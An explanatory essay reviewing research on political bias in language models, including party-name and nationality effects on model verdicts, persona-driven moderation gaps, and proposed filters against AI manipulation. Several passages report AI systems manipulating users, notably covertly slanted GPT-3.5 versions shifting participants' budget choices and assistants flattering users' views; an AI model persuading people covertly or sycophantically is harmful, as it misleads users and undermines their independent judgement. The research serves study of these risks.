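Grok 3's answers roughly matched what both liberal and conservative users wanted to hear. Grok 4.3's answers still did so for conservatives, but no longer for strongly liberal users. When users pressed a second time for an answer, Grok 3 took a position with 56 percent of strongly liberal users and hardly ever with strongly conservative ones, while Grok 4.3 took one with 32 percent of strong conservatives.

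The change barely showed in the overall average, because both versions refused most of the time and each refusal counted as 5.

The new pattern fits what xAI's leaders have said they want. They presented Grok as an alternative to "woke" assistants and, after a 2023 audit found that it leaned left, promised to make it more neutral. But xAI could have changed the pretraining text, ratings, rules and system prompt between the two versions, and Timoneda accepts that the shift may be a side effect of other decisions. The comparison also covers only one topic, and nobody can repeat the Grok 3 half because xAI no longer offers that model.

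### Training for consistency

A developer can reduce a gap without finding its cause. Phan and colleagues retrained Qwen3-14B to write about opposing political subjects in a similar tone and to help equally readily with requests about either. They used about 500 prompts for each goal.

For the prompts about tone, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic. It then rated each of Qwen's answers from 1 to 5 according to where it fell between those two, with 3 earning the highest reward. A model could reach the middle by saying almost nothing, so Gemini also rated how helpful the answer was. The training reward multiplied the two:

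$$\text{reward}=r_{\text{balance}}\times r_{\text{helpfulness}}.$$

Because the researchers multiplied the two scores instead of adding them, an unhelpful answer earned nothing, however balanced it was. On the other 500 prompts, the model earned a reward only for direct and thoughtful help, which discouraged it from becoming cautious about everything.

After training, Qwen's sentiment consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Both final scores were higher than those of any of the much larger commercial models tested. GPT-5.5 scored the test, so the gains didn't come simply from training Qwen to score well with that judge. But the training and the test used the same list of manipulative techniques, so the improvement was probably larger than it would be on an unrelated test.

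The model also improved somewhat on a task the training hadn't covered. The researchers asked it to choose between outcomes affecting the lives of different groups, and estimated from its choices how much weight it gave each group. Before the retraining, it gave every non-white group they tested less weight than white people. Afterwards the weights were closer, though not fully equal.

These results show that a developer can change the behaviour with little effort, at least in a small model, but not where the behaviour came from. The same rewards could reduce a gap whether it began in web text, human ratings or a deliberate instruction. Similarly, Rozado's RightWingGPT used a few hundred examples to give an OpenAI model a conservative lean, but that doesn't mean the original model's liberal lean came from so few examples.

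### What outsiders can learn about intent

Suppose one company tells its raters to reward answers that favour a political party. A second never checks for political bias, and its model learns the same bias from web text. A third finds the bias in its own tests and releases the model anyway. If the three models answer every prompt alike, we can't tell from their answers which company made which model. Someone who thought deliberate design was twice as likely as neglect before testing a model's answers should still think so afterwards.

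Access to the model at each stage of training would narrow down the cause. If its lean appeared only after the company trained it on human rankings, pretraining text alone couldn't be responsible. But this wouldn't establish intent, because the company might not have known what its raters preferred. To establish intent, an investigator would need the instructions to raters, the results of internal tests, and records of who saw those results and what they decided.

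OpenAI's moderation paper shows that the company had found its classifier's bias involving the phrase "black women", treated it as an error and partly fixed it, then offered the classifier to developers knowing that some of the bias remained. Without this record, an outsider looking only at the classifier's outputs could have wrongly concluded that OpenAI wanted to suppress the phrase or had never noticed the problem.

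US federal agencies would need similar records to enforce the neutrality rule in their AI contracts, which prohibits only intentional partisanship.

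## Whether political lean changes how models judge other people's text

Asking a model whether a country should admit more immigrants is different from asking it whether a post about immigrants breaks a rule. Someone who wants more immigration can still see that a calm argument against it isn't a threat, and a moderator with no opinion on immigration may still react badly to one side's vocabulary. Rozado found a partisan gap even in a moderation classifier, which expresses no opinions. We therefore can't use a model's left-leaning questionnaire score to predict how it will treat text written by people on the left and right.

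Most of the relevant experiments test the narrower question of whether a model judges the same text differently when the name attached to it changes.

### Party names

Party names influence how people classify political texts. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer showed this in a 2018 experiment with 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed the real party names, then randomly gave each statement the name of one of four parties or no name. Ten coders classified each statement's position on immigration as positive, negative, or neutral or unclear. They rated statements as more positive about immigration under the Greens' name and more negative under that of the far-right Freedom Party. The names of the two centrist parties had no clear effect.

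Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with two versions of ChatGPT and two Llama models from Meta, all now well out of date. Each model judged all five versions of every statement, so the test is paired. The table shows the percentage-point change in the chance of a verdict with each name, compared with no name.

| Party named | "Positive" | "Negative" |
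|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 |

The name of the centre-right People's Party also made verdicts more negative, but by less.

A model may be right to change its verdict when it sees a party's name. The models had to judge what each statement implied about immigration, and one manifesto's promise of a "modern and objective" policy could mean looser or stricter rules. If the Freedom Party wrote it, stricter rules are more likely. Vallejo Vera and Driggers accept that party names can improve the results if the model's assumptions about the parties are right, but they point out that researchers can't easily check those assumptions. A model that relies on them may also miss when a party departs from its usual line.

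They conclude that party names influence models more than people. They estimate that the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" verdict by 45.6 percentage points for the models and 22 for the coders. The 45.6 applies to a middling statement, which the models would usually call neutral. The paper's coefficients imply that such a statement's chance of a "positive" verdict rose from about 14 to 60 percent. The 13.9 in the table is lower because it is an average over all the statements, including those so clear that no party's name would change the verdict.

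The comparison with people is less certain, because an experiment with ten coders could easily miss modest effects. For the People's Party, the 95 percent interval for the coders' effect runs from about −0.50 to 0.32 on the regression's scale. That range includes the models' effect of −0.40, so people may react to that party's name as much as models do.

### The author's supposed nationality

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested national labels on a much larger scale. They had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model each write 50 statements on each of 24 topics, including Taiwan's sovereignty and the structure of health care. All four models then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements from 0 to 100 percent. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no author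 named and nine times with a different supposed author, such as "a person", "a person from China" or one of the four models. This produced 192,000 ratings.

When no author was named, average agreement was above 90 percent for every pair of models. Attributing the text to "a person from China" lowered all four models' ratings. DeepSeek's fell most, by 6.2 points across all topics and 24.4 points on international relations. On that topic, Grok's fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6, while Mistral's fall of 4.5 could have been due to chance. Attributing the text to an unspecified language model changed the ratings by less than one point.

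DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so loyalty to the developer's country can't explain this pattern. Germani and Spitale infer instead that the models judge a text by whether it matches the view they associate with its author's government. DeepSeek's model gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85 percent when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok similarly gave a statement in favour of universal public health care 95 percent when it came from "a person" and 0 when it came from "a person from the USA".

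If so, people who disagree with their own government are affected most. A Chinese critic of state-controlled media would get a lower rating than a French person who wrote the same words. Labeling an author as Chinese doesn't always lower the rating, though. DeepSeek and Mistral gave statements about the war in Gaza agreement scores about one point higher when they were attributed to "a person from China" than when they were unattributed.

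Germani and Spitale also argue that the high agreement between models undermines claims that some are "woke" and others pro-Chinese. But the models rated statements they had written themselves. Four models with the same political lean would also agree with one another's statements, so the result shows only that these four didn't differ much. The ratings also measure agreement, and a model could disagree completely with a statement without judging that it breaks a rule.

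### Conflicting sources

The name of a real party or country has many associations, so it's hard to know which one changed a model's verdict. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this problem by inventing both the sources and the facts. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose which version was right.

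The researchers first recorded the probability of answer A with no sources named, then attributed the two tables to different sources and recorded it again. They define the model's preference for A's source as

$$P(A\mid\text{sources named})-P(A\mid\text{no sources named}).$$

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 at first and 0.75 once a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B. Its preference for the agency is the difference, 0.20, which excludes any preference it already had for A. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders, because models often favour the option that comes first.

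Eleven of the 13 models preferred claims from government agencies and newspapers to claims from named individuals and social media users. Most models also slightly preferred claims from women, older people and people with academic titles. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the main preference.

Schuster and colleagues then asked the models directly which source was more credible and compared the answers with the models' earlier choices. Political studies lack a comparison like this between models' opinions and their verdicts. In 139 of the 195 comparisons (15 pairs of source types across 13 models), the stated preference had the same direction as the earlier choices and was significantly stronger. In 38, or about a fifth, it had the opposite direction. A model's stated view of a source is therefore a useful but unreliable predictor of how it will treat that source's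 claims. None of the sources was partisan, so political opinions might predict verdicts better or worse.

### Ratings of news sites

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the home pages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. NewsGuard, an American company whose journalists rate the reliability of news sites, had rated 1,188 of them reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

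The models agreed with 85 to 97 percent of NewsGuard's "unreliable" ratings. They made more mistakes about the reliable sites, with GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick calling about a third of these unreliable. To compare political groups, the researchers repeatedly drew 40 sites, the size of the smallest group, from each combination of leaning and reliability. The models called reliable right-leaning sites unreliable more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

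Unlike the experiments with party names, this wasn't a paired test, because the sites published different material. NewsGuard scores sites out of 100, but Loru and colleagues used only the two categories, and reliable right-leaning sites may have scored closer to the borderline. If so, a model that applied one standard to every site would still make more mistakes about them. The models did treat borderline sites harshly. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick labeled as unreliable about three-quarters of the sites that another rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, considered of medium credibility.

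The models seem to have relied heavily on what they had already learned about each site, so it isn't clear that they were judging the text they read. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 for accuracy (1 is perfect) when given only a site's web address and 0.86 when given the whole page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79 in the same two conditions.

Loru and colleagues deny that the results show a partisan preference. They suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in the training text, so the models treat legitimate right-leaning journalism as suspect when it uses similar vocabulary. The words the models gave to explain their verdicts are consistent with this, since those associated with right-leaning sites appeared mostly with "unreliable" verdicts. But the result is no fairer to the sites under this explanation, because a conservative newspaper loses readers whether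 a model marks it down for its vocabulary or its politics.

### Whose judgement the models share

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, asked three open-weight models to rate 27 American and 20 German news outlets by name, then compared the ratings with those of the public as well as experts. The table shows how closely the models' credibility rankings of the American outlets matched those of Media Bias/Fact Check's experts and of people surveyed by YouGov. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

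| | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models ranked the outlets much as the experts did, and the experts' ranking was far closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. Wenzel Neves and colleagues therefore suggest that the models may appear to lean Democratic because they agree with experts. A model that copied the experts' ranking would appear to lean that way even if it had no political bias. All three models' rankings were less opposed to Republicans' than the experts' ranking was.

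This doesn't contradict Loru and colleagues, because a correlation compares only the order of the ratings. A model could rank the outlets in the same order as the experts but rate them all lower, and so call more of the borderline ones unreliable.

The weaker correlations in the table are imprecise. The paper marks the models' correlations with Democrats as statistically significant, but if each outlet counts once, a correlation across 27 outlets must reach about 0.47 to pass the paper's threshold. Chance could therefore explain the models' agreement with Democrats, but not their agreement with experts. The German results show less sign of a left-wing pattern. Llama's credibility ratings correlated more strongly with those of liberal right-wing Germans (0.57) than with those of liberal left-wing Germans (0.45), although neither correlation was significant.

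### If NewsGuard's ratings are wrong

Loru and colleagues count a verdict as a mistake if it differs from NewsGuard's, and many conservatives reject NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard gave the website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to President Trump, a score of 20. According to WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026), a Newsmax spokesman said NewsGuard's founder had started the company "to target conservative media" and deprive them of advertising.

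The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, began investigating NewsGuard in May 2025. NewsGuard sued, accusing the FTC of using its powers to censor opinions it disliked. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026) reports that the FTC withdrew its demand for documents in April 2026. Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites* describes an FTC case against three large advertising agencies, which are potential NewsGuard customers. The FTC accused them of jointly avoiding sites that NewsGuard and other organisations had linked to misinformation, and they settled.

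None of this establishes whether the ratings are fair. NewsGuard says it applies nine published, apolitical criteria. Truthdig's *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* repeats some scores that the Wall Street Journal used to argue that the ratings don't simply follow ideology. The conservative National Review scored 92.5, CNN 80, Fox News 69.5, and the left-leaning MS NOW 49.5. These scores are evidence against a crude bias, but scores for a few well-known outlets can't show whether NewsGuard is fair to right-leaning sites in general.

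If NewsGuard is too harsh on conservative sites, though, the models are probably treating those sites even worse than Loru and colleagues' results suggest. Suppose 100 right-leaning sites deserve to be called reliable, but NewsGuard approves only 80. A model calls 24 of those 80 unreliable, so its measured error rate is 30 percent. It also calls 18 of the other 20 unreliable. Loru and colleagues' method would count those 18 verdicts as correct because they match NewsGuard's, but the model is wrong about 42 of the 100 sites.

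The finding would be weaker if NewsGuard were too lenient on right-leaning sites, because some of the models' apparent mistakes would then be correct. Few of NewsGuard's conservative critics would argue that it is too lenient on those sites.

The models may also have learned the ratings during training. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found that 1.8 percent of GPT-OSS's explanations named one of the rating sources used in their study. If models have memorised experts' ratings, their agreement with experts isn't independent evidence that the ratings are right. But memorisation doesn't explain the political gap, because a model that copied NewsGuard perfectly would make no mistakes by NewsGuard's standard.

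Ordinary readers may not be a good replacement for the experts. Loru and colleagues had 50 people assess Italian news sites by looking at the home page and up to two articles. On the 27 sites that the researchers could compare with a model's verdicts, participants called the sites NewsGuard had rated unreliable "reliable" about as often as the ones it had rated reliable. A more convincing check would have experts chosen by both parties rate the same sites, and would count only the verdicts they agreed on.

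### Assigned political personas

Unlike Germani and Spitale, who changed a text's supposed author, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, changed the persona a model adopted when judging text. They had six open models answer the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, based on short descriptions. For each model, they kept 400 personas that produced extreme answers, then told the model to adopt each one and decide whether posts were hateful.

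On a general collection of 10,000 texts, the personas hardly changed accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B classified 80.8 percent of the texts correctly with no persona and an average of 81.3 percent with one. But it flagged 32.5 percent of the texts under left-libertarian personas and 29.1 percent under right-authoritarian ones. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 36.7 and 31.5 percent, respectively.

The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled as hateful. The table shows the percentage of posts that the two larger text models flagged under left-wing and right-wing personas. An odds ratio above 1 means the left-wing personas flagged more posts.

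| Target of the posts | Qwen2.5-32B: left / right | Odds ratio | Llama 3.1 70B: left / right | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 54 / 37 | 1.98 | 70 / 51 | 2.19 |
| Communists | 51 / 39 | 1.63 | 69 / 55 | 1.78 |
| Democrats | 50 / 44 | 1.24 | 65 / 49 | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 48 / 35 | 1.74 | 61 / 41 | 2.23 |
| Right-wingers | 44 / 50 | 0.78 | 63 / 76 | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 45 / 51 | 0.78 | 56 / 68 | 0.59 |
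| Conservatives | 43 / 51 | 0.74 | 54 / 62 | 0.73 |

Both models became more sensitive to hate aimed at the persona's own side. For posts about right-wingers, Llama's ratio of 0.54 means the odds of a flag were about 1.8 times as high under a right-wing persona as under a left-wing one. These comparisons are valid only across a row, because the posts about Democrats differed from those about Republicans, and one set may have been more obviously hateful.

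By contrast, the left-wing personas of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B flagged more posts whichever side the posts attacked, with odds ratios from 1.5 to 2.5, so they were stricter in general instead of protecting their own side. Civelli and colleagues think larger models may be better at adopting a persona's loyalties. The two Llama models support this idea, but they are the only such pair tested on these posts.

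Every post was hateful, so the experiment measured only under-moderation. It can't show whether a right-wing persona would also flag fair criticism of Republicans. The 688 posts covered seven targets, an average of fewer than 100 each, so a different selection of posts might change the individual ratios.

The results come from models assigned an extreme political persona, so they don't show how the same models judge political hate by default. Civelli and colleagues tested the models without a persona on the general collection, but their comparison for the political posts covers only left-wing and right-wing personas. A model with no persona might match the left-wing ones, fall halfway between the two, or treat both sides' targets alike.

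The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (April 2026) brought this research to wider attention. It describes the same study, which a journal had published by then, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also says that the models judged "criticism" of their own side more harshly, although the political posts were all examples of hate.

### From default opinions to default verdicts

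These experiments are good evidence that a party's name, an author's nationality, the type of source or an assigned persona can change a model's verdict. There is much weaker evidence that a model's default opinions predict its default verdicts.

The persona experiment comes close to testing this, because Civelli and colleagues chose the personas by how the model answered a political quiz. The personas that made a model answer like a left-winger also made the two larger models more protective of the left. But an instruction to act as a trade union organiser, for example, guides both a model's quiz answers and its judgments of insults. It could change both even if the model's views on taxes had no influence on how it judged insults without the instruction.

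Feng and colleagues' hate-speech detectors are better evidence of cause and effect, because they differed only in the partisan text they were trained on. But the effect was small and the models were old.

The errors about right-leaning news sites are what one might expect from a left-leaning model. But Loru and colleagues' explanation, that the models associate certain vocabulary with misinformation, could apply equally to a model that gives centrist answers about abortion and taxes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the models furthest to the left also made the most mistakes about right-leaning sites.

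A direct test could measure the default lean of many models, then give each one political posts from both sides to judge, with all names removed. Reviewers from both parties would first agree on which posts broke the rule. If political lean affects verdicts, the models furthest to the left should make the most lopsided mistakes. Six models, the number in Törnberg and Schimmel's study, would be too few. With 30, a correlation of 0.8 between lean and how lopsided the mistakes are would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.90. Adding the names back in a second round would show how much of any gap came from the names.

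The test should also use current models, because all the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Labels that swayed GPT-4o may have no effect on some newer models, or a stronger effect, as personas had on the larger Llama model.

Researchers could also retrain a model to change its politics, as Rozado did to make RightWingGPT, and check whether its verdicts on the same posts change. If the verdicts barely changed, a model's score on a political questionnaire would be a poor guide to how it moderates.

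## What the gaps imply for filters that protect people from manipulation

Companies' hate-speech rules list the attributes they protect, but a manipulation filter has no such list, because the same appeal can inform one reader and mislead another. Its developer would have to rely much more on a model's judgement, so the kinds of gap that researchers have found in classifiers and assistants could easily reappear.

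### The proposal

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) argues for filters that protect people from manipulation. Barnes expected people to spend a lot of time with AI companions and assistants. She thought these systems could change opinions on a large scale even if they were no more persuasive than a charismatic spouse, because human persuaders are limited by how much personal attention they can give.

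She lists four ways to intervene. Society could avoid building highly persuasive systems, or ban or label the manipulative ones. Individuals could use AI filters to separate manipulative content from informative content, or rely on other aids, such as training in critical thinking. She is most hopeful about labels, bans and filters, but she thinks filters would have to earn the public's trust before persuasive systems become widespread. After that, the people who control those systems could take over any attempt to certify what is truthful.

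Barnes expected persuasion to be easier to train than explanation. She estimated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats, and they could then report whether they had changed their minds. Training a system to explain things correctly requires experts to check the explanations.

She also warned that, even with careful effort, it would be hard to make AI truthful "without locking in our existing biases and assumptions". Her warning is about truthfulness in general, but it also applies to filters, which need some standard for what counts as misleading. As an example of a bad standard, Barnes gives the removal of Facebook posts suggesting that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. A filter trained on those removals would have learned to hide a hypothesis that she thought fact-checkers had wrongly treated as a conspiracy theory.

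In one of her pessimistic scenarios, the protection becomes propaganda. Companies attach automated "context" to disputed posts and tune it by measuring how well it changes readers' minds. They end up training a system to persuade readers of beliefs that come from experts and authorities.

### Whether a filter could recognise manipulation

Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, who both write about AI safety, debated online whether such filters could work. Christiano had imagined a future in which automated systems read his incoming messages first and tell him what effect each one is meant to have. Dai asked how these systems would handle an attacker who told an AI to convert Christiano to an ideology over a long period while keeping every message close to normal conversation.

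Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. An attacker might generate many messages, predict the effect of each and send the one most likely to work. A defender's equally capable AI could make the same prediction when the message arrived, then explain any false inference the message invited or, if the message was a threat, help the reader stick to a policy for dealing with threats.

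Dai doubted that this would work for arguments about values. A filter might correctly predict that a moral argument will persuade someone but have no reliable way to tell whether it should persuade them. He has argued elsewhere that training is easier for attackers because they can check whether the target has adopted the view they wanted, while defenders have no equally simple way to tell manipulation from useful discussion.

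Christiano accepted that there could be a gap. He considered an attacker who thinks of several natural remarks and always sends the one that most favours some conclusion. The defender can see that the remarks keep favouring the same conclusion, but it can't see the ones the attacker held back, so it may not be able to tell a rigged conversation from one in which the evidence really does favour that conclusion. He thought this could happen only when the right answer depended on information that other people had and the reader's AI lacked, or when the reader wanted to defer to other people's judgement.

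This gap matters in political campaigns. Suppose natural remarks shift a reader's support for a policy by zero points on average, with a standard deviation of one point. The most favourable of ten such remarks will shift it by about 1.5 points on average. If the effects add up, 20 remarks selected this way will shift support by about 31 points, whereas 20 unselected ones would rarely shift it by more than 9. A defender could easily detect the selection. But honest campaigners also select their most persuasive arguments, so a filter that treated selection as an attack would flag most political advocacy.

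Dai first guessed that the filter would learn what each of a reader's contacts normally says and treat surprising messages as a sign that someone else's AI had influenced the sender. Christiano said he would rather examine a message's effects than model its sender. Dai's version is still worth considering because looking for unusual behaviour is a simple way to build a filter. With such a filter, if someone changed their mind about abortion and wanted to discuss it with a friend, their own AI might warn them that the friend's filter could block them. Dai feared that moral progress would depend on what filters classed as normal. People might also be unable to work together to correct the filters, because a proposal to change one could look like more manipulation.

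Such a filter would also misjudge many people who changed sides for their own reasons. *Risks from AI persuasion* estimates that about 5 percent of Americans, or 50 in every 1,000, switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Even if manipulation had caused 10 of those 50 switches, a filter that treated every switch as an attack would be wrong about the other 40.

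### Defining manipulation

Researchers also disagree about what manipulation is. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) discusses a "trickery" account, which focuses on the manipulator's intentions. This account works well for a scammer who uses a chatbot to write emails, but less well when the AI system itself influences people in ways nobody intended. A campaign volunteer who sincerely passed on a misleading story would also not count as manipulative under this account.

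In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) defines manipulation without reference to intentions. He calls an AI-generated statement manipulative if it tends to move a person's choice further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has been shown all the publicly available information relevant to the choice and has had enough time to think about it. She doesn't have to reason well or reach the right conclusion. Tarsney wants researchers to be able to roughly recreate these conditions with real people and see what they endorse, without first settling what is rational or good.

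Whether a message counts as manipulative depends on the definition. An advert that openly plays on people's fears would not count under a definition that Tarsney rejects, which requires manipulation to be covert. It would count under Tarsney's own definition if it moved people away from the choices they would endorse.

He defines deception in the same way, but with beliefs in place of choices, which makes the definition easier to put into numbers. Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of *p* before reading a message and *p*′ afterwards, and would endorse *q* under semi-ideal conditions. A message with this typical effect is deceptive if

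$$|p'-q|>|p-q|.$$

If *p* is 0.50 and *q* is 0.60, a message that raises the reader's probability to 0.55 isn't deceptive. A message that lowers it to 0.45 or raises it to 0.75 is deceptive, because the reader ends up further from 0.60 than she began.

A filter can't observe *q*, so it has to estimate it. If it wrongly puts *q* at 0.40, it will flag the message that raises the probability to 0.55 and pass the one that lowers it to 0.45. Both verdicts are wrong, even though the filter has applied the definition properly. If its estimates of informed opinion are consistently too far left, it will tend to flag honest right-wing arguments and pass misleading left-wing ones.

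Tarsney considers it unrealistic to measure *q* directly for every system. Researchers would have to record people's beliefs before they saw a system's output, after they saw it, and again after a long investigation. Doing this for many people and questions would take thousands of hours for a single model. He suggests training filters on a limited number of such investigations, or on ratings from people who have investigated the statements.

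The correct label can also differ between readers. An appeal to join a gun rights group may move one person towards a choice she would endorse on reflection and move another away from a choice he would endorse. A filter that gives everyone the same label therefore depends on an assumption about the typical reader.

Tarsney prefers filters that add context over filters that block content, but he recognises the political risk. He would want the law to require notes giving context on AI-generated content only with very strong assurances that the filters' training was politically neutral. One way to provide these assurances would be to collect the human ratings used in training from a random sample of the population. That would avoid relying on a narrow group of raters, but the filters could still treat opinions that most people find strange more harshly.

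He also worries less about notes on all content than about notes that governments or large companies attach only to content they dislike. Putting a note on everything would stop a filter from singling out one party for notes, but the notes could still be kinder to one side, much as Phan and colleagues found that assistants' answers were.

### Four ways a filter could come to lean

Political bias could enter a filter through its distrust of particular sources. It is reasonable for a filter to consider who sent a message, since a known fraudster deserves less trust. But changing a text's supposed author can change a model's verdict, and several models wrongly called reliable right-leaning news sites unreliable more often than other reliable sites. A filter built on such a model might treat one party's ordinary senders as less trustworthy, whatever they wrote. Tarsney suggests that filters could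 also flag campaigns that regularly use misleading AI-generated content. If a filter identified those campaigns from its own past verdicts, its early mistakes about a campaign would make later ones more likely.

A filter could also treat whole topics as dangerous. If the manipulative examples in its training data were often about immigration, it might learn to be suspicious of the subject itself. Suppose it wrongly flags 12 percent of honest messages about immigration and 2 percent of honest messages about anything else, whichever side sends them. Immigration is the subject of 20 percent of side A's honest messages and 60 percent of side B's. The false positive rates for the two sides are

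$$0.2\times 12+0.8\times 2=4\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6\times 12+0.4\times 2=8\%.$$

The filter removes twice as large a share of Side B's honest messages as of Side A's. A paired test that swapped only the parties' names would show no gap, because the filter treats both sides' immigration messages alike.

A narrow idea of normal opinion could have a similar effect. Dai's hypothetical filter needs an estimate of which views are usual, and any filter based on Tarsney's definition needs an estimate of what informed people would think. Models can misrepresent the range of public opinion. For example, one of the models that Santurkar and colleagues tested put approval of Joe Biden above 99 percent. A filter with that estimate would treat ordinary criticism of him as suspect. A newer model may represent the public better, but its developer would need to check.

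Finally, a personal filter could copy its user's politics and flag the other side's messages. *Risks from AI persuasion* predicts that assistants trained on customer feedback will give users compelling arguments for their own positions and weak versions of opposing ones. A filter that learned from its user's complaints might likewise learn to block messages that the user merely disliked. Sycophancy could add to this problem. In the persona experiments, two larger models became more sensitive to attacks on their assigned side.

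An audit that averaged over users could miss filters' bias toward their users' own side. Suppose every liberal's filter wrongly flags 4 percent of honest left-wing messages and 8 percent of honest right-wing ones, and every conservative's filter does the reverse. If the audit includes equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, it will find a false positive rate of 6 percent for both sides. Yet every user will lose honest messages that might have challenged their views at twice the rate of honest messages from their own side.

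Barnes describes an extreme version of this outcome, in which people fear manipulation so much that they let themselves and their children see only content that matches their ideology. Society then splits into isolated groups that can hardly cooperate. The effect measured in ordinary use was much smaller, with ChatGPT's memory moving its political answers only slightly towards users' own parties. But a filter with a "block more like this" button would get a much clearer signal of what its user disliked.

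### What a small gap would cost

In an invented example, sides A and B each send 1,000 messages, 5 percent of which are manipulative. A filter blocks 80 percent of each side's manipulative messages, but it also blocks 4 percent of side A's honest messages and 8 percent of side B's.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative messages | 50 | 50 |
| Manipulative messages blocked | 40 | 40 |
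| Honest messages | 950 | 950 |
| Honest messages blocked | 38 | 76 |
| All messages blocked | 78 | 116 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 51% | 34% |

The filter lets through ten manipulative messages from each side, so it protects its users equally well against both. But it blocks 38 more honest messages from side B than from side A, which a developer would miss by checking only how much manipulation the filter caught.

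A gap of four percentage points adds up over a campaign. Say the filter wrongly blocks 4 percent of honest messages from side A and 8 percent from side B. If its mistakes are independent, a voter who is sent ten honest messages by each side has a 66 percent chance (0.96¹⁰) of receiving all ten from side A, but only a 43 percent chance (0.92¹⁰) of receiving all ten from side B.

A real filter's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If they depend on the topic, as in the immigration example, the chance that ten honest messages all get through is 28 percent for messages about immigration and 82 percent for messages about other subjects. These rates are the same for both sides, but side B would lose more messages because it writes about immigration more often. Voters who care most about immigration would lose the most information without knowing it.

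Anyone who judged the sides by the number of blocks would also conclude that side B was about 1.5 times as manipulative as side A, even though they are equally manipulative. A filter that kept a record of each sender's blocks could make the same mistake and become even stricter with side B.

The developer could make the filter less strict for everyone. Suppose this halves the false positive rates, to 2 percent for side A and 4 percent for side B, but reduces the share of manipulative messages caught to 60 percent. Side A then loses 19 honest messages and side B loses 38. The difference has halved, but side B still loses twice as many, and 20 manipulative messages from each side get through instead of ten. Setting a different threshold for each side could remove the gap in false positives, but the filter would then catch less of side B's manipulation, and the developer would have to defend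 a rule that openly treated the parties differently.

### Judging techniques instead of positions

A more appealing remedy is to have the filter judge how a message persuades and ignore what it argues for. The filter could flag a false deadline or a made-up quotation whichever party used it. The Center for AI Safety's list of 38 manipulative techniques could be a starting point.

An experiment by Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, provides some relevant evidence. They randomly assigned each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions gave the biased versions their slant. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then submitted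 a final version.

Participants moved towards the model's political side even when it wasn't their own. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education spending by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety spending by 6.6 points and raised education spending by 5.0.

The researchers then had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in these conversations. The three versions used broadly similar techniques, and the remaining differences could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). But they framed the issues differently (p ≤ 0.001). Compared with the neutral version, the liberal one differed most on fairness and economics, and the conservative one on security, health and safety, and policy evaluation.

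This is encouraging for a filter that judges techniques, because such a filter might treat both biased versions alike. But a p-value of 0.07 doesn't show that the techniques were the same, and a larger study might have found a clear difference. The conversations were also with one old model that had been told to take a side, and human campaigners may differ more in their techniques.

A bigger problem is that the neutral version used many of the same techniques as the other two. All three most often used appeals to values, appeals to authority, repetition and oversimplified claims about consequences. A filter that looked for these techniques could not have blocked the conversations that changed people's budgets without also blocking the neutral assistant.

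The filter could also look for slanted framing, which was the clearest difference between the versions. Fisher and colleagues didn't vary framing separately, so the experiment doesn't prove that it caused the shifts. Judging framing would also make the filter depend on political positions again. A conservative who talks mainly about safety when discussing the police budget may be honestly describing what matters to them. Classifying that framing as manipulative would rely on a judgment about how much safety ought to matter.

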